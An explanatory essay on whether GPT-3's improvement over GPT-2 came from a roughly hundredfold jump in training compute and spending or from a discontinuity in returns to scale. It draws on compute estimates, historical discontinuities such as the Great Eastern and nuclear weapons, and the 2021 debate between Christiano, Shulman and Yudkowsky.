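# GPT-3's scale: a jump in training investment or a jump in returns?

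## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the question about them

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts text and can therefore continue it. The San Francisco company OpenAI introduced it in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that training sets. GPT-2, its predecessor from February 2019, has 1.5 billion. The two models share nearly the same design, but GPT-3 could translate, answer factual questions and add three-digit numbers after a few worked examples, while GPT-2 did such things badly or not at all. That is a large improvement for fifteen months. OpenAI may have achieved it by using far more computing to train GPT-3 than earlier models had received, in which case the surprise is the size of the investment. Or the same increase in computing may have begun to improve models more than it used to once they grew large enough, which would be stranger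 and harder to plan for.

### What training does

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The pieces are tokens: a common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. A token in GPT-3's encoding averages about 0.7 of a word, as Brown, Mann and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, build everything on one identity, which makes the probability of a whole passage the product of these single predictions:

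p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write new text, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

The parameters start out at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. During training, the program feeds the model real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token. The number of training tokens is the amount of text the model goes through, counting repeats. GPT-3 went through its copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times and through less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

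Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text held out of training. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and at one in two the loss falls to 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 4 and 2 in these cases. It can be read as the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty. GPT-2's perplexity on Penn Treebank, an old standard test set, was about 36.

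The last quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For models of the GPT type a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derive the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, another OpenAI paper. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working out the nudges afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, explains the doubling. Each layer of the network needs two calculations on the way back, one for its own parameters and one to pass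 the error to the layer before, and each takes about as much computation as the forward calculation.

For a toy model with 10 million parameters and 200 million training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A machine that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would finish in twelve seconds. In a whole day, the same machine performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one petaflop/s-day, the unit that OpenAI's papers use. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute, and doubling both quadruples it.

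Epoch AI calls its version of the formula a heuristic. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the operations that relate each token to the ones before it, which by their own formula would add about 5 percent for GPT-2 and under 2 percent for GPT-3. They also leave the vocabulary table, which turns tokens into numbers, out of the parameter count. This matters in small models, such as those in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), where vocabulary tables make up 15 to 67 percent of all parameters. In GPT-3 the table accounts for only about 0.6 billion of 175 billion parameters, so the rule is more than accurate enough for a comparison across a factor of a hundred. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats it as the common approximation, and the 2026 paper still uses it.

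### The two models

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It is a transformer, a kind of neural network dating from 2017 that uses an operation called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Its training text, WebText, was 40 gigabytes from some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. GPT-2 was itself mostly an enlargement of the first GPT. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a "direct scale-up", with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling test sets without any training on them, and could keep a story coherent for a page or so. It also repeated itself, changed topic without reason and wrote about fires burning under water. Radford and colleagues judged its performance on practical tasks "far from use-able"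 without task-specific training. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to deceive others.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, also from OpenAI and with several of the same people. Brown and colleagues state that they used the same model and architecture as for GPT-2, except that attention in alternating layers covers only a limited band of tokens, which saves computation. The other differences in the network are mostly in size. GPT-3 has 96 layers to GPT-2's 48, each layer is nearly eight times as wide, and the model can take in 2,048 tokens at once, up from 1,024. It has at least ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters on every token. The training run covered 300 billion tokens and took several thousand petaflop/s-days, against tens for GPT-2.

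The training text changed more than the network did. Filtered web crawl supplied 60 percent of it, an enlarged WebText 22 percent, and two collections of books and English Wikipedia most of the rest. Seven percent of the words were in languages other than English. OpenAI's engineers also tried to remove passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to run, but a bug in the filter let some through. Brown and colleagues analysed the effect, found little on most tests, and did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

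### Examples in the prompt

Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it. After the general training, they trained it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples of that task, which changed its parameters. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. For translation, the prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then an English sentence alone, whose translation is the most likely continuation. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction. The parameters stay fixed, so nothing the model picks up from the examples carries over to the next prompt.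 Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises one from its training.

Radford and colleagues had already used the technique with GPT-2, giving it example pairs for translation and factual questions, but the results were poor. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers share enough tests for a rough comparison.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot |
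|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions, percent correct) | 4.1, with examples | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a given text, F1 score) | 55, no examples | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| English to French (BLEU score) | 5, with examples | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 11.5, with examples | 21.2 | 39.2 |

F1 and BLEU measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the model's words match a human answer or translation. GPT-3 without examples beats GPT-2 in every row, including the three where GPT-2 was given examples. Giving GPT-3 examples doubles its score on factual questions.

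Some of this gap has little to do with size. Radford and colleagues had filtered foreign-language pages out of WebText and found only 10 megabytes of French left, so GPT-2 had very little French to learn from. They had also removed Wikipedia, which GPT-3 was trained on several times over, and Natural Questions relies heavily on details from it. CoQA is the fairest comparison of the four because the prompt contains the text that holds the answers. The gain on CoQA is also large, but most of it comes without any examples.

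Arithmetic shows more clearly what the examples could do. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random two-digit additions and 2,000 random three-digit ones. With examples in the prompt, it got all of the two-digit problems right and 80.2 percent of the three-digit ones. Memorization explains very little of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. GPT-2 would hardly have managed the three-digit problems, because a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, more than eight times GPT-2's size, got fewer than one in ten right. GPT-3 could also use a newly invented word. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

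GPT-3 still failed at some tasks a child can do. Given a hundred examples of the task, it correctly restored fewer than 1 percent of words spelled backwards. It scored 49.4 percent on a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would score 50 percent on average.

### Three explanations

In October 2020 OpenAI and Stanford brought together researchers from several fields to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarized the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. They call GPT-2 "functionally similar" to GPT-3, and report that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its data. One participant compared how steadily the models improved to a law of physics. Yet the first research question they then listed was why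 language models improve so much with scale.

"Merely from scale" can mean two quite different things, and the difference shows on a scaling curve, the fitted relation between a model's loss and the compute, parameters or data that went into it. Suppose somebody has drawn that curve from smaller models. A sudden improvement then has three possible sources:

- An input jump is a rise in compute or spending well above its own trend, while the relation between input and result stays as it was; the developer has moved unusually far along the old curve.
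- A returns discontinuity is a point on the curve at which further input suddenly buys much more than before.
- A method shift is a new technique that gives a better result from the same input, and so moves the whole curve.

The three can occur together, and a change in training text like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is itself a small method shift. But evidence can distinguish them, because an input jump shows up in the budget and the other two show up in the curve.

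GPT-3's design is nearly identical to GPT-2's, so a large change in method is an unlikely explanation for its better performance. The other two explanations, a jump in training investment and a jump in returns, both predict that a model a hundred times larger would do much better, so the improvement alone doesn't distinguish between them.

Whether GPT-3 was a jump in investment or in returns matters a great deal for forecasting AI. If it was a jump in investment, forecasters should watch training budgets and expect progress from this source to slow when budgets stop growing so fast. Outsiders can estimate what the chips, buildings and electricity for a large training run cost, and how fast the total is rising. A company that has multiplied its bill by a hundred can do so only a few more times before the bill is more than it can pay. OpenAI already found GPT-3 too expensive to train a second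 time, even though the first run had a known flaw.

A returns discontinuity comes with no such warning. Spending may rise at its ordinary pace and every smaller model may fit the curve, yet the next model may still be far better than anyone planned for, and its developer would be the first to find out. If GPT-3 was a case of this, a forecast that extends the curve from smaller models could fail just when accuracy matters most.

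## How a jump in inputs differs from a discontinuity in returns

Graphs of AI progress usually plot a result, such as a model's loss, against the date. Such a graph can't settle whether GPT-3 came from a jump in investment or a jump in returns, because it runs two relations together. Developers use more compute as the years pass, and more compute lowers the loss. With t for time, C for training compute and L for loss:

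C = C(t) and L = R(C), so L = R(C(t))

C(t) is economic and depends on budgets, chip prices and how much a company will risk. R, the scaling curve, depends on how neural networks learn. A jump in C or a bend in R can make the loss fall abruptly when it is plotted against time. When loss is plotted against compute instead, a jump in C only moves the newest model further along the curve.

Many scaling curves are close to power laws, L = k × C^(−α). The exponent α sets how much a given multiplication of compute lowers the loss, and k depends on the method. While α stays the same, taking logarithms gives a sum:

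change in ln L = change in ln k − α × change in ln C

Suppose a model's loss L follows the power law L = kC^(−α), where C is training compute. A jump in inputs is an unusually large increase in ln C. A shift in method lowers k, which reduces the loss at any given amount of compute. A discontinuity in returns is a change in α itself beyond some scale.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used an earlier form of this division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how little the system responds to that effort. Progress can therefore speed up because people try harder or because the problem gets easier. Both terms are hard to measure, unlike compute and loss, which have units.

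### The same drop from different causes

Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and the exponent is close to the one OpenAI measured for language models. If compute grows fivefold in an ordinary year, loss falls by about 8 percent, since 5^(−0.05) is 0.923. An unusual year could differ from this in three ways.

- **Bigger budget.** A developer uses 100 times as much compute as the year before. The curve is the same as ever, 100^(−0.05) is 0.794, and the loss falls by 21 percent.
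- **New method.** Compute rises only fivefold, but a discovery produces the same 21 percent fall. The old method would have needed a hundredfold increase, so the discovery is worth 20 times extra compute.
- **Steeper curve.** Nobody spends unusually or discovers anything, but beyond last year's scale the exponent is 0.10 instead of 0.05. Fivefold growth now lowers the loss by 15 percent.

In the table, each version starts at a loss of 3.00 with one unit of compute. After the first year, compute again grows fivefold a year.

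| Year | Ordinary growth | Bigger budget | New method | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 (compute 1) | 3.00 (1) | 3.00 (1) | 3.00 (1) |
| 1 | 2.77 (5) | 2.38 (100) | 2.38 (5) | 2.55 (5) |
| 2 | 2.55 (25) | 2.20 (500) | 2.20 (25) | 2.17 (25) |
| 3 | 2.36 (125) | 2.03 (2,500) | 2.03 (125) | 1.85 (125) |

On a graph of loss against time, the bigger budget and the new method produce the same line, so more years of the same data would never separate them. In year 1, the steeper curve only bends downward while the other two drop suddenly, but by year 2 its loss is the lowest of the three.

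The three cases can be told apart on a plot of loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, so that a power law is a straight line. The big-budget model is far to the right of earlier models but on the same line. The new-method model is 14 percent below that line, and its successors follow a parallel line. With the steeper curve, the line bends downwards and moves further below the old one, from 8 percent after one year to 15 percent after two.

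A single model below the line could result from either a new method or a steeper curve. Training a small model with the newest recipe and one unit of compute can help distinguish the two. If a new method is responsible and works at every size, the small model's loss will be 2.58 instead of 3.00. If the curve only steepens at larger scales, the loss will still be 3.00.

Whether a model departs from the trend also depends on which input is measured. If chips became 20 times cheaper in the year of the bigger budget, the hundredfold rise in compute would cost only five times as much. The model would be on the old trend line when plotted against compute, but well below it when plotted against dollars.

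Returns can also diminish along a smooth curve. In the ordinary column, the first year's growth adds 4 units of compute and lowers the loss by 0.23, while the third year's growth adds 100 units and lowers it by 0.20. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. This looks like steady progress on logarithmic axes because each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the amount of compute.

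### Counting progress in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has done the most thorough search for abrupt progress in technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolating the past, and measures its size by how many years early the advance came. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

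A moderate discontinuity is 10 to 100 years of progress at once, and a large one is at least 100 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt advances, then examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They found 63 events that produced a jump of ten years or more, ten of them both large and robust. They had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these numbers are an upper limit on how common jumps are elsewhere.

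This definition measures a jump by progress over time, whatever caused it. In the invented example, the bigger budget and the new method each deliver 2.9 years of ordinary progress in one year, so each is 1.9 years ahead. The steeper curve delivers two years of progress every year, so it gains only one year at a time and would never count as a single large jump.

None of the three comes near the ten-year threshold. With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer would have to multiply it by 5^11, or about 49 million, in a single year to reach that threshold. In a fast-moving field, a result can surprise everybody and still be only a few years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) illustrates its definition with chess programs, which gained a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. That jump is visible on the graph,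 but it is only about half of what the group later required for a moderate discontinuity.

### Which historical jumps came from investment

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) examines the ten large, robust cases for AI Impacts and mentions unusual investment as a possible cause in only two, the steamship Great Eastern and nuclear weapons. In another case, the record temperature for superconductors jumped after physicists found a surprising new family of materials. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when the first aircraft to cross without stopping flew about four times as fast as the best liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none had the range to cross, so the record reflected all that improvement at once. Because it counted only completed crossings, it could jump without a jump in spending or returns.

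Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War is closer to a case of increased spending. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knew of was about one mile. She suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it carried a small payload and couldn't hit a target smaller than a city.

The Great Eastern was a British iron steamship of 1858, about six times larger by volume than any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, for lack of a long record of ships in general. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight. But a hyperbola that rises to infinity in about 1869 also fits the warships well, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. It could hardly have been further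 ahead, because the curve allowed for ships of any size about a decade later. Whether the ship counts as a large discontinuity or a barely moderate one therefore depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data.

Iron partly explains how the Great Eastern could be 692 feet long when the largest wooden ships had reached their practical limit at about 340 feet. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* describes its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, as skipping ahead at the transition from wood to metal. The ship also needed funding. EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* recounts that Brunel believed larger ships were more economical and persuaded the Eastern Steam Navigation Company to take the idea to its limits.

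The Great Eastern never attracted enough passengers or cargo. Its first American venture brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected, and after years of losses its owners sold it for use in laying telegraph cable. AI Impacts attributes the jump in ship size to some combination of technological innovation and poor financial decisions, and Grace calls the investment "apparently erroneous and unforced". A method shift made the ship possible, but its size came from an input jump. Because the investment didn't pay, the rest of the industry took four decades to catch up, and nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

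Measures of size are also prone to jumps. Grace found that trends in the size of some object had more than five discontinuities each on average, compared with about two for trends in general, and that single features jumped more often than measures of overall performance. Anyone who can pay for a bigger object can break a size record. A parameter count is a measure of size, so the hundredfold rise from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is weaker evidence of a break in performance than it may seem.

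### The atomic bomb

The size of a discontinuity, measured in years of progress at the previous rate, depends on how fast the earlier trend was as well as on how large the jump was. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at around 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if one assumes a different trend. The number is so high partly because the earlier trend was so slow. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,000 times as powerful per kilogram as the best earlier explosive, and in a quantity that grows fivefold a year, the same increase would take less than five years.

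AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power per kilogram to the enormous gap between nuclear and chemical energy. No budget could have produced that much power from a kilogram of chemical explosive, so by this measure the bomb was a change in method, regardless of its cost.

Early atomic bombs brought no jump in explosive energy per dollar over TNT. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while building an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Averaged over the nine bombs that the United States had built by 1946, and including development costs, the figure was $111,000. The total was $20 billion, enough to buy nearly two million tons of TNT, with more than ten times the explosive energy of the nine bombs. The comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive, while the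 bombs' price covers complete weapons.

The savings from nuclear weapons came later. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile held more than a hundred weapons, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same destruction.

The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace lists this "massive investment" among the features that might explain the discontinuity. A nuclear bomb needs a critical mass of material, so no one could start by building a small version on a small budget. But as AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out, the United States began as soon as it realized that a bomb was feasible, rather than waiting until it could afford one, and by then the bomb was already worth the money. A few years earlier, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*,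 even physicists didn't generally think nuclear weapons were possible. The discovery that they were possible prompted the spending, so an unusual budget can't rule out a jump in returns, because the people who approved it may have been responding to one.

The bomb came up again in September 2021, in a written discussion between Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how abruptly AI will advance. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects mostly gradual progress, treated nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what is plausible. He thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country with about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, though the project took only a couple of percent of the American total.

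Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance far more abruptly, replied that with enough freedom to choose the measure, somebody could draw a graph on which even the atomic bomb seemed to continue the existing trend. That's a fair warning, and a good safeguard is to choose a measure for some reason other than its smoothness. Cost per unit of destruction qualifies because armies care about it and search hard for ways to improve it. AI Impacts thinks such measures may tend to move gradually for the same reason.

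### AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Many people remember the win as the great surprise of modern AI. AI Impacts' finished case studies cover chess and image recognition but not Go. On its page about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the group mentions a claim that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was a discontinuity, but says it had not investigated the claim.

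By Christiano's own estimate, Go programs gained about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year from 1980 to 2015. An early AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years before, and faster hardware during play explained about one of those stones. The gain was therefore close to the old trend.

AlphaZero was a larger step. Christiano put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on Elo, a rating scale for players. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate, 11 more than the time that had passed. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play inflates ratings, which left seven to nine, but his overall best guess was ten. That would barely qualify as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' threshold.

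Christiano's explanation was that there had been "extremely little investment" in Go. AlphaGo's prototype took much more engineering effort than any earlier attempt, and DeepMind then improved it with far more compute than previous projects had used. Carl Shulman, another researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, agreed in a later discussion with Yudkowsky, part of the same debate. He said DeepMind had enormously increased the money spent on Go software, and that this analysis was a big part of why he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. Because he bet before the match, his analysis counts for more than an explanation found afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* also identifies hardware as critical to the program's performance.

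Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, because going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He suspected that someone had picked stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the leap look predictable. Christiano answered that each of his stones stood for a roughly constant difference in Elo, and that the graph of the old trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

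Spending must explain much of AlphaGo's improvement over earlier Go programs, but nobody can say how much. Christiano and Shulman describe the rise in spending but give no series of budgets to plot against playing strength. DeepMind also changed the method by adding neural networks that proposed moves and judged positions, and its own data indicate that these made the program stronger. Nobody has tested how well an older Go program would play with DeepMind's budget. The closer it came to AlphaGo's strength, the more of the improvement we could attribute to spending rather than the networks.

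Another question is why no one had spent the money before. AI Impacts argues that if more hardware bought outsized gains in AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. On this view, extra hardware produces a sudden jump only when the opportunity to use it is new. That assumes developers notice the opportunity and act on it. Few people cared enough about Go to spend the money. Shulman thought the neural network field had failed for a decade to scale up to the point where money became the limit, and he considered this an ordinary historical mistake. Where such mistakes are common, a developer can jump far ahead just by spending what others could have spent.

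### What would count as a true break

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky kept asking what observation would show that the world was behaving as he expected. Shulman answered that it would be huge kinks in the graphs of loss on automated programming or on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The kinks would have to come from a local discovery, not from scaled-up inputs, with an effect much bigger than the jumps that followed inventions like the transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

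By this criterion, the bigger budget in the invented example is not a break, even though loss falls by 21 percent in a year. The new method might be one if the discovery were large enough. The condition about inputs also calls for a plot of loss against compute, because only that plot shows whether the inputs account for the drop. Shulman pointed out that the scaling experiments before GPT-3 had held the architecture fixed. The resulting curve therefore doesn't include the effect of new discoveries, so a later model of the same design can be checked against it.

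Shulman didn't expect such a kink. He thought software progress, as measured in games and by loss on standard tests, had been fairly continuous, with no cases of ten years' progress in a single year. Yudkowsky accepted that kinks were much more likely on his own view, but he didn't predict any within three years, and he doubted that a sharp drop in loss would require an advance much bigger than the transformer. A few smooth years would therefore do little to refute Yudkowsky's position, while one clear kink would be strong evidence against Shulman's.

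The criterion does not account for a curve that becomes steeper. In that case, the loss falls faster than the old trend predicts without any new discovery, and the change appears only because developers kept scaling up. Shulman's wording would exclude this case, but for a forecaster it is still a break in the trend.

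## How large the step was and what paid for it

GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI spent roughly a hundred times as much compute and money to train it. The total amount of text in the training run hardly changed.

| Input | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 117 |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 300 to 420 billion (estimates) | 300 billion | 0.7 to 1 |
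| Different tokens among them | about 10 billion (estimate) | about 240 billion | about 24 |
| Training compute | about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP (estimate) | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | about 116, plausibly 40 to 350 |
| Cost at rental prices | about $43,000 (estimate) | $5 million to $12 million (estimates) | about 120 to 280 |

The row for training tokens may look wrong because, by most guesses, GPT-2 processed at least as many tokens as GPT-3. GPT-2 had only 40 gigabytes of training text, so OpenAI ran the model through it many times. GPT-3 went through most of its text only once. Multiplying the size of each of GPT-3's sources by the share that the run covered gives about 240 billion different tokens.

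Nearly all the extra compute therefore went into a bigger network rather than longer training. Brown and colleagues made this choice based on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling experiments, and describe GPT-3 as a much larger model trained on far fewer tokens than was typical. Google had trained its T5 models on a trillion tokens, and Facebook had trained RoBERTa on two trillion, even though the larger version of RoBERTa has only 355 million parameters.

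### How much compute GPT-2 used

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in an appendix to its paper. It used the standard rule, 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. It gave no such calculation for GPT-2, nor the number needed to make one, which is how many times the training run went through WebText, GPT-2's training text.

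Outsiders can estimate undisclosed training compute in two ways, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models. One is to count operations with the rule above, guessing whatever the developer left out. The other is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed they reach. Utilization in large training runs is usually 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since developers often don't report utilization.

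One version of Epoch AI's database assumed that GPT-2 made 100 passes over 3 billion tokens. That makes 300 billion training tokens and 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so GPT-3 used 116 times as much compute. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, arrived at about 42 passes over some 10 billion tokens, though he calls the numbers shaky. They imply 420 billion training tokens and 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would lower the ratio to 83. The two guesses about the size of WebText differ by a factor of about three, but the totals are close because the smaller guess is combined with more passes.

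Estimating GPT-2's compute from its hardware gives a similar result, though the number of chips is uncertain. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who was working elsewhere when it trained GPT-2, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that the training used 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and Google rented them out in boards of four. Synced (2019), a technology publication, counted 16 rented TPUs as 64 chips but charged for 16 when it calculated the cost of training Google's BERT model. Karpathy's 32 chips at $8 are therefore probably 32 boards, or 128 chips. Each chip can perform about 123 trillion operations a second at its peak, so 128 chips running for a week at 30 to 50 percent utilization would perform between 2.9 × 10²¹ and 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If there were only 32 chips, GPT-2's compute was a quarter of that, and GPT-3 used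 several hundred times as much compute as GPT-2.

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database an error band that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The band is a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer has reported every detail, a factor of 10 when someone had to guess an important one, and a factor of 31 for the most speculative entries. GPT-3 belongs in the narrowest band, but GPT-2 is harder to place because the number of passes over its training data is uncertain. An error of up to a factor of 3 in GPT-2's compute would put the ratio of GPT-3's compute to GPT-2's anywhere from about 40 to 350, and an error of up to a factor of 10 would widen that range to about 12 to 1,160.

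The narrower range is more believable because estimates from token counts and chip counts roughly agree. It also fits the statement by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI that a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters took "tens of petaflop/s-days" to train, since 20 to 90 petaflop/s-days would put the ratio between 40 and 180. That statement may not be a measurement of the original GPT-2 run, though. Their appendix omits GPT-2 but lists a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters at 27.5 petaflop/s-days, and they may have had a model like that in mind.

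### The models in between

OpenAI brought out no larger language model between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but other companies did.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's parameters, as a multiple | GPT-3's compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ (estimate) | 117 | 116 |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA, August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ (estimate) | 21 | 40 |
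| T5-11B | Google, October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 16 | 9.5 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft, February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.6 × 10²² (estimate) | 10 | 20 |

The estimates for Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG come from the usual rule. NVIDIA and Microsoft each trained their model for 300,000 steps on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 157 billion tokens in total. T5-11B used twice as much compute as Turing-NLG despite being smaller, because Google trained it on a trillion tokens. T5 would have used even more if it were built like GPT-3, but one half of its network takes in text and the other half produces it, so each token involves only half of the parameters.

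By February 2020, the largest model of this kind was 11 times the size of GPT-2, and GPT-3 was about 10 times the size of that model. Other companies took a year to make the first roughly tenfold increase, and OpenAI made the second in three months. Of the earlier models, T5-11B had used the most compute, and GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much.

GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model except sparse ones, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Brown and colleagues mention earlier sparse models with as many as 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 is less than twice that size. Leaving sparse models out is reasonable because they need much less compute than their parameter counts suggest, but having to do so is another reason to put more weight on compute than on size.

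Outside language, developers had already come close to GPT-3's compute or perhaps matched it. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* puts DeepMind's 2017 Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP each. Google's Meena, a chatbot, reached a similar scale early in 2020. GPT-3 appears to have used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, but only about ten times as much as the largest earlier models in the table and at most about three times as much as either Go program. GPT-2 is a low baseline, since even RoBERTa, which came out a few months later with a quarter of the parameters, took about 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, more than Epoch AI's assumptions imply for GPT-2.

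### How much of the increase was money

A developer can get more compute by spending more, by buying chips that do more for each dollar, or by keeping the chips busier:

training compute = dollars × peak FLOP per dollar × utilization

Hardware gets cheaper, but far too slowly to matter here. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a trend in which the peak speed of graphics chips, or GPUs, per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would have bought 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much computing when GPT-3 came out as it did fifteen months earlier. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly faster rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which makes it 1.5 times.

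GPT-3 used 116 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Hardware improvements account for a factor of 1.41, so if utilization did not change, spending must have risen by a factor of about 80. On a logarithmic scale, the hardware accounts for only about 7 percent of the increase in compute. If OpenAI had kept to GPT-2's budget and waited for chips to improve, it would have needed about 17 years to afford GPT-3's compute.

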